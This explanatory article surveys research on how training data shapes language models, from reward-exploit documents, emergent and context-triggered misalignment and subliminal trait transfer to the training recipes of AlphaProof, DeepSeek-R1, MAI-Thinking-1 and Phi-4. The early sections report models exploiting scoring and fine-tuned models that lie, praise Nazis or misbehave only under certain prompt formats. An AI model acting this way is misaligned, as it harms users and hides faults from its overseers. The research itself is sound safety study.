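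Jose and Stastny then tested whether documents could provide the same protection as the prompt. Before RL, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented such exploits as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. The model's answers then described the exploits favourably, even under hostile questioning, and endorsed its own. But after the same RL, the four models trained on documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than every model trained without them. The documents had caused some misalignment on one test before RL, but the gap remained when they left that test out.

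Documents worked when they had no existing association to overcome. Jose and Stastny wrote another set of documents that linked exploiting scoring with consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. After RL, models that had read these documents gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Neither RL nor the documents had this effect alone.

Their explanation is that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and 200 million tokens were too few to undo it. The cheese experiment created a new association, which may be why it succeeded. They tested one model on one set of tasks and trained only a small set of added parameters, so more extensive training might work better. Still, the results show that similar content can have opposite effects in a prompt and in training documents, and that a developer can't judge the documents' effect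 just by asking the model what it now believes.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

Supervised fine-tuning can spread misconduct from one task to others without any reward. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming.

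The most informative control kept the same flawed code as the answer but changed the request so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples appeared to behave normally. The harm came from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions, so inspecting the answers alone would not have distinguished the two datasets.

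The broad effect seems to depend on characters that the model learned about in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified patterns of internal activity that bad fine-tuning strengthens. Strengthening a single pattern in a well-behaved model made up to 62 percent of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected to these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small group of patterns during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. These patterns existed before fine-tuning, so a few bad examples can have a large effect by bringing out a character that the model learned from much more text.

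### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

A developer might hope to cancel out bad examples with good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models on general questions. They asked each question in two ways, once normally and once with an instruction to answer inside a piece of Python code. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

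| Insecure code in the data | How the model had to answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | Normally | Below 0.4 | Below 2.1 |
| 20% | Inside code | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90% | Inside code | 25.0 | 43.3 |

Mixing good examples with bad ones taught the models to misbehave only in certain contexts. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code looked safe on a standard test, but it gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when the format resembled its bad examples. Training on good examples after the bad ones worked much better. After 10,000 good examples, only 0.41 percent of answers inside code were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

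Giving the bad examples an innocent purpose had a similar weakness, because an explanation that limited the harm in one context could trigger it in another. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect. In another experiment, models trained with an inoculation prompt later misbehaved under harmless instructions, such as an instruction to be a direct, honest assistant.

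It also mattered which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give such answers. When the test included the same instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own false answers, and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen3-32B's. When the test used a similar but harmless instruction, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. Using a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

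Both sets contained confident falsehoods in reply to the same questions, so visible content doesn't explain the difference. The result resembles the finding that models forget less when they train on their own attempts. Including written reasoning also reduced the problem. RL usually provides both the model's own attempts and written reasoning, so inoculation prompting may leave less hidden misalignment after RL than after most of these SFT experiments.

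### Traits that pass through numbers

A careful reader of the training data in these experiments could still see that the code was insecure or the trivia answers were wrong. Alex Cloud and colleagues removed that clue in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then used SFT to train a student model on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than it had before this training.

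The explanation is that the same parameters control everything a model does. Imagine a model with a single parameter, w, that continues a list with the number 200w and gives cats a rating of 3w. Its developer raises w from 1 to 1.1 to make it like cats more. This raises the rating from 3 to 3.3, but also the number from 200 to 220. A student model that starts with w = 1 and learns to produce 220 must also end up at 1.1, so it rates cats at 3.3 even though its training data never mentioned them. If a different model also starts with w = 1 and produces 200w, but rates cats at 5 − w, learning to produce 220 lowers its rating from 4 to 3.9.

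Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to changes in the parameters, and let η be the size of the student's learning step. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did and learns by reducing squared error:

> change in the teacher's outputs ≈ JΔ
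>
> student's first step ≈ η JᵀJΔ
>
> overlap of that step with Δ ≈ η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. The theorem covers only a small step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. Cloud and colleagues generally found no transfer between models with different starting points, which is consistent with the theorem.

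In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students on number lists from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and compared them with students trained on lists from unbiased models. The first column of results gives the share of students that ended up preferring the animal more strongly than any comparison student. The second gives the typical rise in the animal's probability among those students.

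| How teacher and student are related | Share above every comparison student | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for models with 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The largest effects between different models often came after long training that damaged the students' language ability. Sharing a pretrained model is therefore not required, but it makes the effect far stronger for number lists.

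Other evidence suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in larger models only when they trained a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. Tang and colleagues, however, produced it in a small model by training the whole model. Nief and colleagues also found that the student usually showed the trait only when the test used the same standing instruction as training. In one case, a student named wolves in 50 percent of answers with the same instruction but in only 13 percent without it. A developer who changes the instruction may therefore never notice the trait, or may bring it out by accident.

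Subliminal learning is the strongest evidence that the source of training data can itself matter. In most other comparisons, changing the source also changes the facts, reasoning or style, and any of these could explain the result. Here, the teachers with and without the trait did the same task in the same format, and a reader could find nothing about animals in the lists. The stronger evidence is that the same kind of list had a large effect on one student and little on another, depending on how closely the student was related to the teacher, which no description of the data alone could have predicted.

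The trait must still depend on something in the numbers, since two identical lists would have identical effects whoever wrote them. Tang and colleagues traced part of the effect to how often a biased teacher used each number. They drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies, and these artificial lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in their small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in a set of larger OLMo models. Which model produced a text determines patterns in it that people can't recognise. A developer can't remove these patterns by filtering for unwanted opinions, and so needs to know which model produced the text.

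A model can also acquire a trait through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student never saw any text from the judge, but its own preference shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 48 versions of the experiment. The shifts were small. A fairly typical one changed the relative probability of two animals by about 7 percent, compared with a run whose judge preferred the other animal. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the score that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared. They detected no transfer from judges built on a different family of models.

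## What released systems and published recipes show

Most of the controlled experiments used models much smaller than the ones companies release. Released systems provide evidence at full scale, but it is harder to interpret because two systems usually differ in size, design, amount of computation and data all at once, and developers publish only part of what they did. If a system reaches a certain level without some kind of data, then that kind was not necessary for that level, but the success of a system trained on five kinds of data is weak evidence about any one of them.

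### Games and proofs

AlphaGo first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then from playing against itself. It beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves without human games and beat that version 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a copy of the new network on human games. The copy predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught network was the stronger player within a day. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and played about 44 million games of chess against itself.

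In these programs, experience replaced human data entirely. But the programmers had supplied the rules, which determined exactly what every move led to and who had won, so the programs could look ahead by search and score any number of games.

A computer can check mathematics too, but a prover cannot play against itself and needs a supply of problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof gets these problems. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. Given what remains to be proved, it proposes a tactic, a short command that changes the problem into a simpler one or splits it up. AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. A search tries many sequences of tactics, and its results train the network that guides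 the next search.

Before it began practicing, AlphaProof's network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 single steps from human proofs. Silver and Sutton's figure of 100,000 human proofs counts whole proofs, so the two numbers are compatible. A version of Google's Gemini model produced the practice problems by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. The translations did not have to be accurate, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so a mistranslated problem was still useful for practice. Practice replaced most of the human proofs that AlphaProof would otherwise have needed, but people still wrote the original problems.

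At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Gemini had suggested answers for AlphaProof to prove or refute. AlphaProof took two to three days to reach each solution, practising on variants of the problem during that time. It solved 33 percent of past Olympiad problems with two minutes of processor time each, and 58 percent when it practised on variants of each problem for an average of 500 processor-days.

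*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system whose language model learned without practice, from millions of theorems and proofs that a program had generated. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. Synthetic text could replace human proofs because a program can work out what follows from a random diagram.

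### Why DeepSeek put examples back

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason without any worked examples in post-training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from the base model DeepSeek-V3 and ran RL with the GRPO algorithm. The score depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions:

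> 10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.3 million attempts

The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

R1-Zero had much more to start from than AlphaZero did. These are the main things that each system relied on:

| System | Human examples of the task | Earlier text | Source of tasks | Source of the score |
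|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions | None | The game | Rules of Go |
| AlphaZero | None | None | The games | Rules of each game |
| AlphaProof | 300,000 proof steps | 300 billion tokens | 1 million human problems, translated | Lean |
| R1-Zero | None in post-training | 14.8 trillion tokens | About 208,000 questions | Known answers and program tests |

DeepSeek has acknowledged that some of the web pages in its pretraining text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have been trained on model-written reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Its success shows that a model pretrained on a lot of text can do without worked examples in post-training, a much narrower result than AlphaZero's.

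R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues first ran SFT on a few thousand readable, conversational examples, then RL on reasoning. They followed this with SFT on a larger set, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts at about 800,000 examples, and a final round of RL. The scores after each stage show what the examples changed:

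| Test | R1-Zero | First examples | RL on reasoning | More examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

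The first examples gave R1 most of its advantage in following instructions, which R1-Zero's training had not rewarded. R1 stayed behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. The examples may have narrowed R1's reasoning, but the cause isn't certain because R1-Zero could also write answers twice as long late in its training. Guo and colleagues separately tested the effect of rewarding the model for keeping to one language. Its reasoning became easier to read, but its performance fell slightly.

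The largest gain on open-ended requests came from the last round of RL, in which reward models scored answers to general requests. Guo and colleagues trained the helpfulness reward model on judgements that DeepSeek-V3 made using the prompt format of a benchmark for open-ended requests, so some of the gain may reflect preparation for that kind of test. They used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer risked teaching the model to exploit the reward model. For tasks that no program could score reliably, they relied on examples from human annotators and only a few hundred steps of RL.

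The few thousand early examples also raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 percent, which is about 70 percent of the gain that R1-Zero made in 5.3 million attempts. However, DeepSeek had built many of them from R1-Zero's own answers, so this is another case of SFT reusing experience. DeepSeek compared SFT and RL more directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 47.0 percent on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of its own RL and 72.6 percent after SFT on R1's answers.

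### A model pretrained only on human text

Microsoft has decided against this kind of copying. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report on a model of that name released in June 2026, adopts the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, argues that a model that imitates another remains tied to its teacher's design choices and struggles to adapt to new situations.

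Microsoft's model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers, then added 3.55 trillion from the same sources in midtraining. Microsoft added no model-written text and tried to remove any that the sources contained. Language models helped extract useful passages, but they could only keep or delete text. More than half of the training tokens were code, and some of that code dated from 2025, so AI assistants had probably written a little of it.

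The results were good but not the best available, even among models from the first half of 2026. Microsoft took the other models' scores from their developers:

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Graduate science questions | 84.2 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 52.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Work in a command-line terminal | 46.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

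Human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49 percent of comparisons and Sonnet in 45 percent, but they preferred Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52 percent to 43. The model's weakest result was on terminal work, for which it had no dedicated practice environments. It had learned to use a terminal to repair software, but that skill evidently carried over only in part.

These scores show that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without synthetic text in pretraining or another company's model as a teacher. They do not test Microsoft's claim that such a model is easier to steer and improves for longer under RL. The main text of the technical report contains no comparison with a similar model that had learned from synthetic text or a teacher. A fair test would train two copies of one base model, let only one of them learn from a teacher, and then give both the same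 long run of RL. DeepSeek's comparison of the two routes on a 32-billion-parameter model doesn't settle this either, because the copy that learned from R1 received no further RL.

Microsoft compared its base model with others on private text that none of them should have seen. Microsoft's model predicted code, science and mathematics slightly better than Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, whose pretraining data included rephrased text. But Kimi K2 had trained on about half as many tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, did better than both. The ranking is therefore weak evidence for or against pretraining only on human-written text.

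Microsoft trained two earlier models on about 20 trillion tokens each, using the same sources in different proportions. One mixture contained much more science and mathematics, and the other was about half code. The science-heavy mixture did better on a held-out science test in small models and early in the large runs, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it about halfway through. Microsoft suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8 percent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the other. An exchange rate measured in small models can therefore lead to the wrong choice for a large one, which is a reason for caution about many of the pretraining experiments described earlier.

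### Synthetic practice and self-distillation

Microsoft used a lot of model-written material after pretraining. To teach the model to use tools, Microsoft had language models turn short descriptions of workplaces, such as a travel agency or a warehouse, into more than 150 simulated environments with databases and 130,000 tasks. For software work, it started with 102 million proposed changes to public code and ended with 265,617 problems that it could test automatically. Most candidates failed, often because the tests were unusable or the software would not run. AI judges and a reward model trained on human preferences scored answers that programs couldn't check. Experiments on subliminal learning through scores suggest that those judges are another way for one model to influence another.

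The synthetic environments are consistent with Microsoft's rule about pretraining, because their text sets up a situation in which the learner still has to act and find out what happens. AlphaProof used its translated problems in the same way. However, the environments depend on how well a language model can imitate a real business, so practice in them may also teach the learner the simulation's mistakes.

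MAI-Thinking-1 also learned a great deal by imitating earlier versions of itself, a method called self-distillation. Microsoft saved successful attempts from RL and used SFT to train a fresh copy of the base model, or a newer base model, on them. About a million attempts were enough for the new model to match the one that had produced them. Much larger sets gave little extra benefit and risked making the answers too uniform for further RL. Adding new problems helped more than adding attempts at the same ones. Attempts saved at several late stages of RL prepared the model better for further RL than attempts from the final model alone, perhaps because they varied more.

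Microsoft then used the same method to combine three specialist models, one trained on science and competitive programming, one on tool use, and one on helpful and safe conversation. The final model therefore learned most of its reasoning from other Microsoft models. When Microsoft changed the base model, it could use recorded experience in place of new experience, but RL afterwards still improved the result.

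### A model pretrained mostly on model-written text

Microsoft has also published nearly the opposite recipe, for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024. The model is old and small by current standards, but Microsoft described its data in unusual detail. Synthetic text made up 40 percent of the pretraining data, and rewritten web pages another 15 percent. The rest was ordinary web pages, code, books and academic papers.

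Phi-4 outperformed its teacher model, GPT-4o, on graduate science questions (56.1 to 50.6 percent) and competition mathematics (80.4 to 74.6), so a model trained on synthetic text can surpass its teacher on some tests. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on tests of following detailed instructions (63.0 to 84.8) and recalling obscure facts (3.0 to 39.4). Small models generally store fewer facts, so much of the gap in recall comes from Phi-4's size.

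Another experiment by the Phi-4 team is more informative because it compares models of about the same size. The team trained two 13-billion-parameter models without ordinary web pages and compared them with Phi-3-medium, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. The model trained only on synthetic text was better than Phi-3-medium at programming and mathematics but scored 14.8 points lower on trivia. The other model, for which rewritten web pages made up half the training data, scored 7.7 points lower on trivia. These results agree with the controlled experiments in which training only on rewritten text left gaps in everyday knowledge.

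MAI-Thinking-1 has about 70 times as many parameters as Phi-4 and was trained with far more RL, so comparing their scores would reveal little about synthetic text. Each recipe shows only that its own approach can work.

### Discoveries

Language models now solve open problems, so training on human text does not limit a system to repeating what people have written. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns how often one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, and Aristotle turned it into a proof that Lean could check. AI systems have since solved far more famous problems, but the companies publish little about how they trained them.

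The outline of the training is known in this case. OpenAI pretrained its model on a large body of text, including public web pages, then used RL to improve its reasoning. Harmonic trained Aristotle, also a large language model, with RL in which Lean checked the proofs. Nobody had written the proof before, so starting from human text did not limit these systems to what that text contained.

The discovery does not show which kind of training made it possible. Pretraining supplied the known techniques of number theory, and RL presumably made the model better at combining them and noticing errors. Lean ruled out faulty proofs, and people chose the problem and decided when to try again. To separate these contributions, a developer would have to retrain the same system without one of these parts and see whether it still found the proof, which would be very expensive at this scale.

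### What post-training takes away

Companies often publish a base model together with its post-trained version, which also allows a comparison across many developers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test how well models predict what people do. Its dataset contains about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. A model scores well if it gives a high probability to the answer each person actually gave, including wrong answers such as one participant's judgement that "seaplane" is not an English word.

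Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across three model families. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. It grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Qwen models, even though the base models kept improving. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

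Post-trained models picked people's most common response less often than base models did, so being too sure of the most likely answer can't be the whole explanation. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the biases and shortcuts that a base model learns from human text. Most released models went through both SFT and RL, so the study can't establish which has the larger effect.

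Fine-tuning can also improve predictions of human behaviour. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in some of these experiments, predicted behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better than before, even on tasks outside its training data. The loss therefore comes from what developers post-train models to do, and different data can reverse it. This loss matters little to someone who wants correct answers, but a developer who wants to simulate patients or pupils may do better with a base model. Adding a participant's age, nationality and other details to the prompt made almost no difference.

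### Where the recipes agree

DeepSeek and Microsoft disagreed about whether a model needs worked examples before reinforcement learning, but the rest of their post-training looks much the same. Both started with models trained on trillions of tokens of text and had them practise on problems that a program could score. Both then saved good attempts for supervised fine-tuning, and used learned judges for qualities that no program can measure. They also added the same kind of reward for keeping to one language. This suggests that text, practice and examples are complements in a general-purpose model.

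Agreement between the companies is weaker evidence because they did not reach it independently. Microsoft used a version of DeepSeek's algorithm and began its science training with R1-Zero's prompt. R1-Zero is better evidence, because DeepSeek tried leaving the examples out, found specific faults and put the examples back. The systems that used no human examples or earlier text, AlphaZero and AlphaGeometry, worked in narrow domains with complete rules.

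The recipes differ most on how much model-written text to include in pretraining. Microsoft has used none in one model and more than half in another, and both reason well for their size. Model-written and human-written text therefore seem to be partial substitutes for reasoning, so developers can choose between them on other grounds. Microsoft sells MAI-Thinking-1 to businesses partly by promising that it can trace the training data, which is a reason to leave out model-written text even if it would have raised the scores.
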